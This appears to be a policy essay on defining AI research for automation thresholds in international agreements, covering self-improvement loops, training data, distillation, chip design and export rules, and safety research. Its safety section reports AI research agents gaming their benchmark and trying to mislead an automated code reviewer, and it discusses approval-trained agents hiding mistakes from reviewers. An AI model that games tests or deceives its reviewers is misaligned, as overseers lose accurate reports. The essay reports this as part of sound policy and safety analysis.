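*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) offers a line that doesn't depend on distinguishing research from production. It sorts 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 along two axes. The first is what a system improves: its behaviour once in use, its weights (the internal numbers that training adjusts), the evaluator that scores it, or the research process itself. The second is how closed the loop is, from a person reviewing every change, to automatic scores guiding changes while people audit the results, to no human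 review.

They call a loop *bounded* if the system improves against a fixed standard outside itself. In an *open-ended* loop, the system also changes the standard or the machinery of improvement, and nothing outside holds it in place. The bug-repair loop could be either:

| Version of the loop | What improves | Who checks | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers approve every batch of tasks | Weights | A person, each round | Bounded |
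| Fixed tests score the attempts, and staff decide on release | Weights | Staff, at the end | Bounded |
| The model also rewrites the scoring rules, and staff decide on release | Weights and evaluator | Staff, at the end | In between |
| The model rewrites the scoring rules and nobody reviews the result | Weights and evaluator | Nobody | Open-ended |

A boundary at the last row would exempt labeling firms and nearly every company that adapts a model to its own business. It would also exempt the work in nearly all of the survey's 1,250 papers, because they describe bounded loops that people audit.

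Bounded loops tend to work better than open-ended ones. Chen, Wang and Qu find that self-improvement tends to be strongest where the check is strictest, as with a mathematical proof checker or a program's tests, and weakest where a model judges its own output. They cite an experiment in which models from three companies criticized and revised their own output for ten rounds without outside information. The amount of new content in each revision fell by 55 per cent, but a single outside check in the third round raised it again. A rule that covered only open-ended loops would exempt AlphaEvolve, which has already used fixed tests to help speed up Google's AI infrastructure, and would cover systems that mostly repeat themselves.

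Like the Beijing formula, their threshold is better suited to a government that fears losing control than to one that fears being overtaken. A developer could stay below it by keeping one auditor at the end of the loop.

The survey covers only a sample of papers, one person classified them, and work inside frontier laboratories appears only where the companies chose to publish it. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that a data loop could run unattended for long. In one study it covers, a model's success rate at programming rose and then collapsed, sometimes nearly to zero, even though the automatic score was accurate throughout.

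### Data against algorithms

Developers change several things at once, so it is hard to tell how much of a model's ability comes from data work. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* claims that all the improvement between models of one generation, such as Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, comes from post-training, because they share a pre-trained model. Even if that is right, post-training gains can come from better algorithms and more computing power as well as better environments.

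Experiments that vary only the number of environments isolate the effect better. In *GUI-GENESIS* (2026), researchers used software to generate small applications for a model to operate, and performance rose steadily as the number of environments increased from 240 to 969. The test applications came from the same generator, so the result is weak evidence about real software. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), which reviews several such experiments, treats the number of environments as something developers can scale up in its own right, as they do model size.

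Most measurements of algorithmic progress concern pre-training. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72 per cent of the measured efficiency gain, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Most of the rest came from a new rule for balancing a model's size against the amount of text it trains on. This rule is an algorithmic result about how much data to use, so even this estimate doesn't cleanly separate algorithms from data.

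*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) splits rising benchmark scores into the effects of scale, methods that all firms share and factors specific to one firm. Scale had the largest effect at the frontier. Among successively smaller models with the same score, shared methods and firm-specific factors contributed about equally. The firm-specific part could be private data, private methods or both.

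Some studies deliberately leave out gains that come through training data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) excludes distilled models because the computing power of the final training run doesn't include what was used for the teacher model or synthetic data. This makes sense for measuring efficiency, but a government that used such estimates to judge a rival's progress would miss gains from distillation.

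The evidence supports the conclusion that better data and environments can produce large gains on particular skills while the algorithm stays the same, but it doesn't give a percentage for data. How far those gains spread to other skills is disputed. In Kantrowitz (2026), *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, Chetan Rane of Scale AI, a data company, says there is proof of some generalization but also "fundamental limitations". Andrew Ho, who left OpenAI to sell training data, argues in The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher bets $100 billion will flow into training data* that most work depends too much on context to be turned into a task that can be scored automatically. Ho has an interest in saying so, but IFP also lists data bottlenecks among the things that could limit growth in capability even after full automation of AI research. If Ho and IFP are right,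 a list of AI research activities should include making data for messy real-world work, which is one of the slow ones.

### Who does the work now

Researchers have shown that models can do nearly every step of making an environment. The pipeline in *Agent World Model* (2026) produced 1,000 environments, and whenever the generated code failed to run, it sent back the error message so the model could fix the code. According to the same paper, DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used its own pipeline to make thousands of environments for its V3.2 model.

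Developers nevertheless pay people a great deal for this work. Contracts for environments often run to six or seven figures a quarter, according to Barber and Denain, and Anthropic reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year. Barber and Denain's interviewees complained that many AI-written copies of websites are too buggy to be useful. Finding experts is easier than managing them and checking their work, and one researcher wondered how to make sure that contractors were "not just using LLMs". A developer may therefore not know how much of the data it buys was made by people, so the automated share would be uncertain even if nobody tried to manipulate it.

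Spending is a poor guide to how much this work matters. The billion dollars is small beside the $19 billion that OpenAI was expected to spend on computing for research and development in 2026. But one firm estimates that developers use about $2,400 of computing power to train on each task, which is more than most tasks cost, so a bad task wastes more than its price.

Companies well outside the AI industry now supply training data. Jacobs's *Slack chats and internal data from failed startups* describes SimpleClosure, which winds up failed startups and has arranged nearly 100 sales of their messages, documents and code, for $10,000 to $100,000 each. Inc. Russia reports that Micro1 plans to spend $1 billion on company records within a year, and that one of its sellers, a recruitment agency, handed over its Slack messages and customer database.

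### Leaving data out, or counting it

If the boundary leaves data out, a developer can keep its training code unchanged, let AI systems write tasks and grade the attempts, and release better models every few months without any of that automation counting toward the threshold. It would have to relabel little of this work, since a team that writes practice tasks already calls itself a data team. The feedback test supports including data work, because the improved model writes the next tasks and can also do other research.

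Counting all data work would make the definition too broad. It would cover the recruitment agency, consultants who write rubrics for good slides, and a bank that fine-tunes an open model on its own letters. No government would regard these as part of a rival's research effort. If people did most of this work, counting their hours would also lower the automated share.

A middle option is to count choosing tasks, building environments and designing scores as AI research when a frontier developer uses the result to train its own leading models. The rule would apply whether the developer's staff or a contractor did the work, and it would exclude the sale of raw documents. Whether infrastructure work counts likewise depends on the system it supports.

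Suppliers could not apply such a rule by themselves, because they often don't know how customers use their products. A customer can use the same environment to train a model, to collect good examples for another model to imitate, or to test a finished one. One founder told Barber and Denain that it would be "pretty hard" to say how customers divide their use between the first two. In *Off-the-Shelf Frontier Data*, Scale AI offers ready-made environments within weeks, along with hacking exercises for measuring dangerous abilities before release. A customer who used the exercises for that purpose would be doing safety work, but another could use them for training.

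### When one state's output trains another's model

Distillation lets one country's AI systems do data work for another's developers. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reported that in September Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. The same month, the NSA, CISA and FBI made a broader accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which names six Chinese firms and calls distillation the core of their AI development.

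These are allegations from interested parties. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by SCSP, an American think tank that shares the agencies' concern, notes that nobody has independently verified Anthropic's counts, and that a narrowing gap between American and Chinese models does not prove that distillation is the cause. Fudan University (2026) observes that Anthropic's February announcement also defended American export controls on chips.

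Others doubt that distillation matters so much. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that it gives a model's reasoning a good start but is far from the main driver of Chinese progress. Interconnected expects that losing access would set some independent Chinese laboratories back for a while and hurt the large companies less. Thinking Machines, an American laboratory, in turn used synthetic data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to fine-tune its model Inkling, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. American firms also sell Chinese laboratories roughly half a billion dollars' worth of data, by ChinaTalk's estimate.

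Anthropic and the American agencies both accept distillation as a legitimate technique and object to taking a competitor's output without permission. But permission does not change what the student model learns, so a boundary based on AI progress would have to treat authorized and unauthorized distillation alike.

States would also have to decide whose automation the work counts toward. If a Chinese developer trained on Claude's answers, AI would have done the data work, and the developer's automated share would rise. If the American government responded with sabotage, it would be punishing automation that an American company's model had supplied. Blocking the accounts would be cheaper and safer. IFP recommends that American agencies help companies counter such extraction. China might see that differently, since American gains are less frightening to it while some of them leak to Chinese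 developers.

The traffic included more than data work. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that operators linked to Alibaba also used Claude to develop training infrastructure, study model architectures and build reinforcement-learning environments. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly passed their own customers' conversations to Claude and trained on its replies. A single such exchange would have answered a customer, recorded a use of the product and produced an example for distillation.

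## Chip design and manufacturing

A better chip takes a year or more to reach the data centres that train models, whereas a better practice task can improve a model within weeks. AI systems do a growing part of chip design. In June 2026 OpenAI and Broadcom (2026) unveiled Jalapeño, OpenAI's first chip, and credited OpenAI's models with speeding up parts of its design. When states define AI research, it is hard to decide how much weight to give chip design, because its contribution is large but takes so long to arrive.

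### How companies make a chip

Designers begin with the *architecture*, which sets how many arithmetic units a chip has, how much memory sits beside them and how data moves between the two. Engineers then write the *logic*, a description of the circuits in a specialized language such as Verilog. In *verification*, they check that description for errors, mostly by simulation. In *layout*, they use software to place the components on the chip and route the wires between them so that signals arrive in time. The design then goes to a factory, a step called *tape-out*. The factory prints the circuits on silicon (*fabrication*), and another plant joins the processor to its memory chips (*packaging*).

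Engineers can't patch a finished chip the way they patch software. *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) puts the cost of a set of masks, the stencils for printing a chip, at more than $30 million for one of the newest processes. It estimates that the whole effort for an advanced chip costs more than $400 million and takes a team of hundreds 18 to 36 months. Krishna, Krishna and Chin all work for Verkor, a company that builds a chip-designing agent, so they have an interest in stressing how slow the usual method is.

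### What AI does at each step

Agents can design small circuits with little help. In *Design Conductor*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) gave their agent 219 words of requirements for a simple processor. In 12 hours it wrote the logic, tested it and produced a layout. It found errors by running programs on the simulated processor and comparing the results with those of a standard simulator of correct behaviour. One mismatch led it to discover that the processor, when handling jumps in a program, kept executing instructions it should have discarded. The finished design would perform roughly like an Intel Celeron from 2011. It used an academic model of a manufacturing process, so no factory could have made it as it stood. Sceptics suggested that the agent's underlying models had seen open processor designs in training, an objection the Verkor team calls specious.

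Two months later the team gave an improved agent a Google paper about compressing the memory that language models need while they answer. The agent took 80 hours to design an accelerator for the method, from architecture to a layout for a reconfigurable chip. In an older manufacturing process, the accelerator would cover 5.7 square millimetres, against about 800 for a leading AI chip. A shortage of simulation servers limited the full-model test to 64 fragments of text, while real use would involve thousands. According to the Verkor team, verification often takes more than half of the spending on a chip, and this test suggests that faster labour alone won't remove the constraint.

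In other projects, people still direct the work. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), agents wrote, optimized and verified a processor's logic, but a person set the goals, suggested features, approved the work and decided when to stop.

People at OpenAI designed Jalapeño, a full-size commercial chip, with AI's help. Infobae's *OpenAI revela cómo diseñó el chip Jalapeño* (2026) reports that the team averaged fewer than 100 people. Engineers described parts of the chip in a language close to ordinary programming, which suited the models, and a tool translated the result into Verilog. AI-guided optimization made some of the matrix-multiplication units 10 per cent smaller than a version that people had optimized. By the end of the project, OpenAI's newest models could work directly in Verilog and came close to operating some design tools on their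 own. OpenAI is now applying the same approach to hardware from the chip designer AMD.

Richard Ho, who runs OpenAI's hardware programme, describes the limits of AI's role in designing the company's chip in Tom's Hardware's *‘This is how AI should be used’*. The team used standard software from companies such as Synopsys and Cadence for the final checks, because "there's no real alternative today", and AI replaced none of its engineers. A revised version of the chip delivers up to 25 per cent more performance per watt than the original, which suggests that the first version contained oversights, though nobody outside the company can tell whether people or models made them.

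Chipmakers have long used machine learning to spot defects, but AI seems to have played a small role in making the Jalapeño chip. OpenAI and Broadcom credit AI with design and optimization. Broadcom handled the silicon implementation, and TSMC manufactures the chip.

AI had its fastest effect after the first chips came back from the factory, when OpenAI's models wrote the low-level routines that make the hardware do useful work. In one test, performance rose from 0.31 per cent of the chip's theoretical limit to 88.94 per cent in about 40 hours. For selected parts of another model, the AI-written routines ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as the designers' own, according to ETN's *OpenAI optimoi ensimmäisen oman piirinsä tekoälyagenteille*. All these figures come from OpenAI.

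| Step | What AI does now | Wait before a data centre benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Explores options for small circuits, while people direct large chips | About two years |
| Logic and verification | Writes circuit code and tests, and traces faults | More than a year |
| Layout | Shrinks blocks and runs design tools, with standard software for final checks | Most of a year |
| Fabrication and packaging | Helps to spot defects, with few published gains | Months for a new technique, years for a new factory |
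| Routines for finished chips | Writes and tunes them | Days |

The routines in the last row are already part of infrastructure engineering, so a boundary that includes infrastructure covers the chip work that brings benefits soonest, even if it excludes chip design and manufacturing.

### The dispute over AlphaChip

Claims about AI in chip layout predate today's language models. In 2021 Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google reported in *Nature* that a reinforcement-learning system could arrange a chip's large blocks in under six hours. They wrote that its results matched or beat those of human engineers, who needed months. Google used the system, later named AlphaChip, for its own AI chips.

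Critics inside and outside Google objected that the comparison was too weak. Andrew Kahng's group at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the method and reported in 2023 that commercial software and an older search technique often did better. Google's researchers replied that the group had not trained the system on earlier chips and had used much less computing power. *Nature* investigated the paper and did not retract it.

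Experts spent years disputing whether AI had beaten ordinary software at one step of chip design, even though the method had been published. OpenAI's 10 per cent figure rests on the company's own comparison, and a rival government would have less information than Kahng's group had.

### How long one chip takes

The often-quoted nine months for OpenAI's chip cover only the time from the first logic code to tape-out. The project took a little under 20 months from the first architecture to the first chip, so architecture and fabrication took up to 11 months more. The first chips came back in May 2026, and TechCentral's *OpenAI and Broadcom build a chip to rival Nvidia's Blackwell* reports that OpenAI plans to deploy them by the end of the year. That would add about seven months, so an idea from the project's first day would take about 27 months to reach a data centre.

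Ho says the design stage, which took nine months here, usually takes 18 to 24, which would have made the total 36 to 42 months. Cutting the stage to nine months therefore made the whole chain only 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast, as Amdahl's law would predict. If AI did the design instantly, the other 18 months would remain, and the chain would be at most 2.3 times as fast as before.

New chips can arrive more often than every 27 months, though, because projects can overlap. OpenAI's second chip was approaching tape-out before the first had reached a data centre, and a third was in development. Ho still doubts that OpenAI will repeat the nine-month sprint back to back. Progress also depends on manufacturing technology, and a chip that is 2 per cent better doesn't justify replacing a fleet.

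### Why one draft treaty restricts chip research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, wants states to halt the development of superintelligence. Its draft treaty, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would limit both the computation in a training run and certain research. Separate clauses of Article VIII restrict the design of "more performant or more efficient AI chips" and advances in the fabrication of AI-relevant chips and their components.

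The first reason is that chips grow substantially more efficient every year, so a fixed budget buys more computation. The second is that a data centre with more efficient chips uses less electricity for the same work, which makes it easier to hide. For example, on three public models, Jalapeño does 1.5 to 1.9 times as much AI work per watt as the systems OpenAI compared it with. A hidden facility that needed 10 megawatts with those systems would need between 5.3 and 6.7 with Jalapeño.

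The fabrication clause protects inspectors' ability to count chips. Inspectors could track chips because few companies can make them. TSMC produces around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, ASML alone makes the most advanced printing machines, and two or three firms dominate the fast memory that AI chips need. A new manufacturing method outside this supply chain could produce chips that nobody counts. Factories could keep making existing designs under monitoring, so the treaty would separate research from production even within one company.

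MIRI's reasons fit its treaty, which is a ban, better than they fit an automation threshold, which can be delayed by adding activities to the list. An efficient chip uses the same electricity whether a person or an AI system designed it, so the concealment argument supports limits on better chips rather than a measure of how much chip design is automated. The efficiency argument does apply to a threshold, because AI-designed chips would drive the chip technology loop.

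### Why others would leave chips out

Besides the delay, critics can point to the size of the industry. Scher and colleagues count 896,000 staff at ten large hardware companies and round this to about a million. More than half of them work for Samsung and Huawei, which also make phones and many other products. According to the draft, the crucial researchers may number only a few thousand.

A trigger based on the automated share of AI research would depend heavily on whether the list counts a million chip workers or only 3,000 chip researchers. MIRI's team estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers. Suppose AI systems did all the work of those 5,000 and none of the chip work, and the rule weighted activities by staff. The automated share would be 0.5 per cent if the list counted the million chip workers, and 62.5 per cent if it counted only the 3,000 chip researchers.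 Counting the whole chip industry would therefore keep the share very low even if AI laboratories were fully automated.

Chip design also serves many purposes. In *Design Conductor 2.0*, the same agent that built the accelerator designed an encryption circuit for data-centre networks, a fast adding unit, and a function for a network switch that sums the results that chips exchange during training. The encryption circuit has almost no bearing on AI progress. The switch would speed up training even though it isn't an AI chip, and the adding unit could go into AI chips or other products. In his later paper on checking research restrictions, Scher lists AI chip design as only "potentially" restricted, while suggesting that inspectors could monitor design tools and factories.

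### How American rules define an AI chip

A drafter could build on US export controls, which already separate AI chips from other chips, as Scher and Thiergart (2024) note in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. The US Commerce Department has had to revise its definition because Nvidia kept designing products that fell just outside it.

The first version of the US export rule, in October 2022, covered chips that scored at least 4,800 for performance and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The score is a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. Nvidia then sold the A800 in China, which computed as fast as the A100 but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second, and later the H800, a similar variant of its faster H100. DeepSeek reported that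 it trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

In October 2023 the department dropped the condition on data exchange. It kept the threshold score of 4,800, renamed the score *total processing performance*, and added a limit on *performance density*, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The density limit keeps designers from avoiding the rule by splitting one restricted chip into two smaller ones. If a chip with a score of 4,800 and an area of 800 square millimetres is split in half, each half scores 2,400 but still has a density of 6. Both remain restricted because the rule covers any data-centre chip with a score of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. A second tier with lower limits covers somewhat weaker chips.

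Nvidia responded with the H20, whose score of about 2,370 and density of about 2.9 were just below the limits of the second tier. Its memory was very fast, which matters a great deal for running models, but the rule didn't measure memory speed. In April 2025 the US government required a licence for the H20 anyway, but relented that summer.

The 2023 definition covers chips that MIRI and the Commerce Department might treat differently from training chips. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* reports that Jalapeño does 13.4 quadrillion operations a second in a four-bit format that may be too imprecise for training. Its score is still 53,600, more than eleven times the limit. Covering such chips is probably right for an automation threshold, since research agents run on inference chips.

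The Treasury Department's rule on outbound investment, in force since January 2025, defines activities as well as products. It bars Americans from certain investments in Chinese companies that design chips above the main export-control limits, write chip-design software, or do advanced fabrication or packaging. Investors must report many deals with companies that design, make or package other chips. The rule lists the steps of chip production separately and has a middle category for work that a government wants to know about but not forbid. Its effect on designers is hard to measure, because American investors had already pulled back from Chinese chip firms. A Chinese company that wants American money has a reason to keep its designs below the limits, as Nvidia did with its exports.

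### A gaming processor that trains models

Nvidia sells the GeForce RTX 4090 for gaming, but it also trains small models well. The 2023 export rule exempts chips not designed or marketed for data centres if they score below 4,800. The RTX 4090 scores about 5,285, so the exemption didn't apply. Nvidia released the RTX 4090 D for China, with fewer active units and a score of about 4,700.

The new card qualified only because Nvidia marketed it to gamers. Its density is about 7.7, well above 5.92, so the same chip marketed for data centres would have needed a licence. Buyers can still use gaming chips in data centres, and trade reporters described workshops in China that moved the processors from gaming cards onto slimmer boards that fit into servers.

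MIRI's draft counts total computing power, regardless of how the chips are marketed. It requires monitoring for any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s (a combined total processing performance of 253,184) or more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory.

| Test | RTX 4090 | RTX 4090 D |
|---|---|---|
| Marketed for data centres | No | No |
| Score of 4,800 or more | Yes | No |
| Density of 5.92 or more | Yes | Yes |
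| Needs authorization for export to China under the 2023 rule | Yes | No |
| Number of cards in one building that triggers MIRI's monitoring | 48 | 54 |

A gaming café with 54 good computers would therefore count as a monitored cluster, although Scher and colleagues meant to set the limit high enough to spare ordinary people. The limit does make secret training slow, since sixteen H100s at full speed would need about two years to reach the computation at which the draft bans a training run. But as gaming cards get faster, fewer machines would be needed to reach the limit, so either more cafés would come under inspection or the limit would have to rise. The draft's notes on Article VIII accordingly say that the treaty might have to restrict research on consumer hardware that trains models efficiently.

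A separate question for the automation threshold is whether AI's work on designing such a card counts as AI research. Frontier developers train on data-centre chips with more memory and faster links, so the card does little for their next model. However, Nvidia uses closely related circuits in its gaming and data-centre products. If AI made the matrix unit of a gaming card 10 per cent smaller, the data-centre chip could get the same improvement. A rule that counted only chips marketed for data centres would let managers exclude the shared work by classifying it as gaming.

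A better rule would track the circuit instead of the product, and count design work if the circuit later appeared in chips that a frontier developer used for training, experiments or research agents. This rule is easy to apply to Jalapeño, which TechCentral says only OpenAI will use. It is harder to apply to Nvidia, whose engineers may not know which products will include a circuit when they design it. Inspectors might have to wait a year or two to learn whether the work counts, but the circuit can't speed up anyone's research before it is in use.

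## Alignment and safety research

A state has good reason to want its rivals to do safety research, because a loss of control in one country could harm the others. If this work counted toward the automation threshold, a developer could increase its risk of being sabotaged by doing work its rivals want. But safety researchers use many of the same methods and chips as colleagues who make models more capable, and their results can make the next model better at AI research. An exemption for safety research could therefore also protect some of the work that rivals fear.

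Safety research includes alignment research, tests for dangerous abilities, defences against misuse and the monitoring of AI agents. Some of it hardly affects later AI development. Testing whether a finished model could help somebody make a pathogen, for example, doesn't improve the model. Alignment research is harder to separate from AI development, because it usually changes how a model learns, and a model that does what people want is also a better product.

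### From safety method to production step

Reinforcement learning from human feedback began as safety work. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted to teach AI systems goals that nobody could write down as a formula. People watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and picked the better one. The robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 of these choices, which took a person less than an hour to make.

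With a language model, people compare two answers to the same question. The developer then trains a second model, the *reward model*, to give each answer a score that predicts the choice. The usual formula is:

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores one point more than B, the formula predicts that people will choose A 73 per cent of the time. If the lead is three points, it predicts 95 per cent. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

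The reward model learns which answer people preferred, but not why. The score rises in the same way whether an answer won because it was more honest or because its code worked. In 2022, OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. ChatGPT used nearly the same method later that year, and developers now routinely train models on preference data. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) cites about 300,000 preference pairs for the open Tülu 3 models and more than 1.4 million human comparisons for Meta's Llama 2-Chat.

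In a 2023 essay, Christiano defended the work on training models with human feedback. He argued that researchers had to solve the easy alignment problems before the hard ones. He also argued that human feedback had mattered less to commercial progress than critics supposed, because imitating good examples worked nearly as well. Even if he is right, a 2017 exemption for safety research would have covered the method, and a few years later it would have covered a standard step in making chatbots without any developer having to relabel its work.

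### What automated safety researchers have done

Anthropic has run two trials of AI agents as safety researchers. In the earlier one, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave the agents an open problem called *weak-to-strong supervision*, a small-scale version of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. A weak model labels training examples, getting some of them wrong, and a stronger model learns from those labels. Ideally, the strong model ends up nearly as good as if all the labels had been correct. The measure is the *performance gap recovered*:

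PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score)

The best possible score is what the strong model reaches after training on correct labels. Suppose the weak teacher is right 60 per cent of the time and the best possible score is 80 per cent. A PGR of 0.23 then means the student is right 64.6 per cent of the time, and a PGR of 0.97 means 79.4 per cent.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. These scores are shares of a gap, and the agents worked a total of 800 hours, about seven times as long as two people working eight-hour days for a week. IFP nonetheless describes the results as performance improvements of 97 and 23 per cent within a similar time budget.

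The agents had to predict which of two chat answers people would prefer, as a reward model does. The team tried one of the best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, but the half-point gain was within the noise. If the gain had been larger, a single discovery would have been both a safety result and a product improvement.

The methods transferred unevenly to other tasks. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best one reached 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, while the second-best made the coding results worse. The agents also tried to game the test. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct and told the strong model to choose it, ignoring the teacher. Anthropic disqualified such entries. It says the problem it chose was "unusually well-suited to automation" because success had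 a single objective measure.

The second trial covered ten known alignment failures, including flattery, deception, reward hacking and obedience to malicious instructions hidden in documents. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature, propose a method and use it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program then tested the model on three to five public benchmarks and scored the method by the geometric mean of the improvements. For example, a method that closed 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the gap to a perfect score on three benchmarks scored 26 per cent. A method that made no improvement on one of the benchmarks scored zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by improving on only one.

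The agents' leading methods beat the untrained model on all ten failures, on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods that the team then tried on models up to 4.7 times as large kept their gains. For comparison, 28 people with experience in safety research contributed ideas on seven of the failures. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which the team implemented without letting them revise it. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

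Chen, Wen and Kirchner do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people could not learn from results and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero once the team excluded ideas that harmed the model's general ability. The trials also gave different results on how much human direction agents need. In the first, agents made much faster progress when people gave each of them a different starting point, but in the second, starting from a researcher's idea made no difference.

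A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods the agents proposed. Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a lucky score, but a few had tried to mislead the automated reviewer that approved their code.

The final experiment came closest to frontier development. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data to correct the ten failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours, the best version scored 65 per cent on an automated audit, compared with 72 per cent for the released model, and used only about 2,400 training examples. The audit covered only the failures Sonnet 5 was trying to fix, so the result is weak evidence of the model's alignment in general. Because Sonnet 5 could only create data, a boundary that counts training data for frontier models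 would include this experiment, regardless of how that boundary treated safety research.

### The safety work that is hard to check

Both trials depended on tests that people had built beforehand. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that the most important safety work has no such tests. Nobody can safely give an advanced system real power to see whether it misbehaves, so researchers have to judge the strength of indirect evidence, which people often do badly. Agents trained to win human approval would tend to make the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to notice, even without intending to deceive anyone.

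Combining evidence is another weak point. Suppose five tests each have a 10 per cent chance of missing a dangerous tendency. If the tests are independent, all five will miss it once in 100,000 cases. But if there is a 5 per cent chance that all five rest on the same mistaken assumption, the chance that they all miss it is about 5 per cent, or 5,000 times higher. Agents that share weights and training data are especially likely to share assumptions.

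Automation will probably speed up capability research more than the hardest safety work, because capability researchers get quicker feedback when they train a model, test it and adjust the training. Judging safety evidence could be one of the last tasks that people hand over to AI, which might delay by years any trigger that requires AI to do every listed activity.

### Trying to measure safety separately from capability

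A state might avoid arguing about researchers' intentions if it could measure whether their work improves safety or just general capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) is the best-known attempt to do this. The paper uses its title to mean presenting gains in capability as progress on safety. Dan Hendrycks, who later co-wrote the MAIM proposal, was a co-author.

They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, including mathematics, medicine and common sense. A statistical technique called principal component analysis combined the 12 scores into the one weighted sum that best captured the differences between the models. This sum accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation, so they used it as a capability score. Next, they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the rankings:

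ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety, the squared differences add up to 4 and ρ is 0.8, or 80 per cent. Identical rankings give 100 per cent and reversed ones give −100 per cent.

| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
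|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving chat answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Hard science questions, used in research on supervising stronger AI | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking choices in games | −49.9% |
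| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion back | −66.8% |

The capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5 per cent on average. By that standard, four of the safety benchmarks behaved like more capability tests, and a developer could improve its results on them just by training a bigger model. Sycophancy got worse as models became more capable, so work on that problem is more clearly separate from capabilities research. The choice of metric also mattered a lot. Researchers use both the Brier score and RMS calibration error to check whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, but in language models the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 95.5 per cent and RMS calibration error at only 20.1 per cent.

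Later studies have made such measurements look less reliable. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested up to 22 models on four benchmarks for AI agents. In one benchmark, models judge whether records of an agent's behaviour are unsafe. The share of harmless records that models judged correctly correlated at 0.85 with general knowledge among the first nine models, but at only 0.16 among 20. A program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models with valid results on the benchmark's main score.

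Benchmark labels are a problem too. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that safety benchmarks meant to measure the same thing often rank models differently. Scores on one well-known test of social bias correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. Ren and colleagues warned in 2024 that developers were reporting a version of that test as a safety result, and it is still often the only bias test reported in commercial releases.

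A safety score can also fall as ability rises. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives the example of GPT-5, which people might judge less safe than GPT-2 because only GPT-5 could help design weapons. A negative correlation between ability and safety scores may then mean only that stronger models can do more harm.

A state could still turn the method into a rule by exempting research on any benchmark whose correlation with capability is below 40 per cent, the level that Ren and colleagues call low. Work on sycophancy would be exempt and training for better chat answers would count, which seems reasonable. But the rule would classify research by its goal, regardless of technique. In Anthropic's second trial, 95 per cent of the agents' methods for reducing power-seeking used preference optimization, a family of techniques that developers also use to make chatbots more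 helpful.

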